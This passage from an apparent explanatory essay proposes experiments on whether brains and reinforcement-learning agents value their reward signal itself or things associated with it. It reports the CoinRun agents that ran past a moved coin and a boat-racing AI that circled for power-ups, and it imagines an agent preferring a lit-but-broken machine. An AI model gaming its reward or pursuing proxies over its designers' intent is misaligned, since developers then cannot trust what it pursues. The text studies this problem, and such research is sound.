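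A wiring diagram alone can't settle the question, because the same wiring can work differently when an animal is hungry than when it is full. Researchers would also have to silence the parts of the brain that learn in an animal that has never tasted sugar, then see whether sugar still activates its dopamine neurons. They could repeat the test with pain and with other rewards.

If dopamine neurons responded only to things the animal had learned about, dopamine couldn't be carrying an innate standard, though a different chemical might be. The reward inference would lose its support from brains only if researchers also found that no other innate signal could train the animal.

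### Building agents with innate and learned parts

The value inference is the easiest to test, because researchers can build the agents and inspect their internals. In 2022, for example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far end of the level. The agents got a reward only for reaching the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end.

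This differs from a more famous failure that Chen and Macosko mention, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. The boat's designers chose a poor reward and the AI pursued what they rewarded, whereas the CoinRun agents had a good reward but learned to pursue something else.

A closer test of Byrnes's model would use agents with a fixed reward function, a world model that starts from random weights, and a critic that learns to evaluate what the world model represents. Suppose such an agent repairs machines in a simulated workshop, and a simple detector gives it a reward whenever a green light comes on. During training, the light comes on and a chime sounds at the same time whenever a machine starts working.

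The researchers would then separate the repair, the light and the chime. One machine would work without a light, another would light up while still broken, and a third would only chime. They would see which machine the agent chose before it could learn anything new. They could also find and suppress the agent's internal representation of the repair, the light and the chime in turn, to check which ones its plans depend on.

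Suppose researchers train 100 agents that differ only in their random starting weights. If the value inference is right, some will pursue working machines or chimes instead of the light. If at least 95 pursued only the light, and this held when other things accompanied the reward, the inference would be wrong for agents of this kind. Designers could then predict what such an agent would want by reading its reward function, but the agent would still prefer a broken machine with a green light to a working one without it.

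The same experiment could compare different designs. Some agents could apply the reward function directly to the outcomes they imagine, and others could start with a trained world model. If only the agents with learned critics pursued the wrong things, developers would have a reason to avoid relying on them. Developers would also have to repeat the test with much larger world models, because an agent with more concepts has more things it could come to value by mistake.
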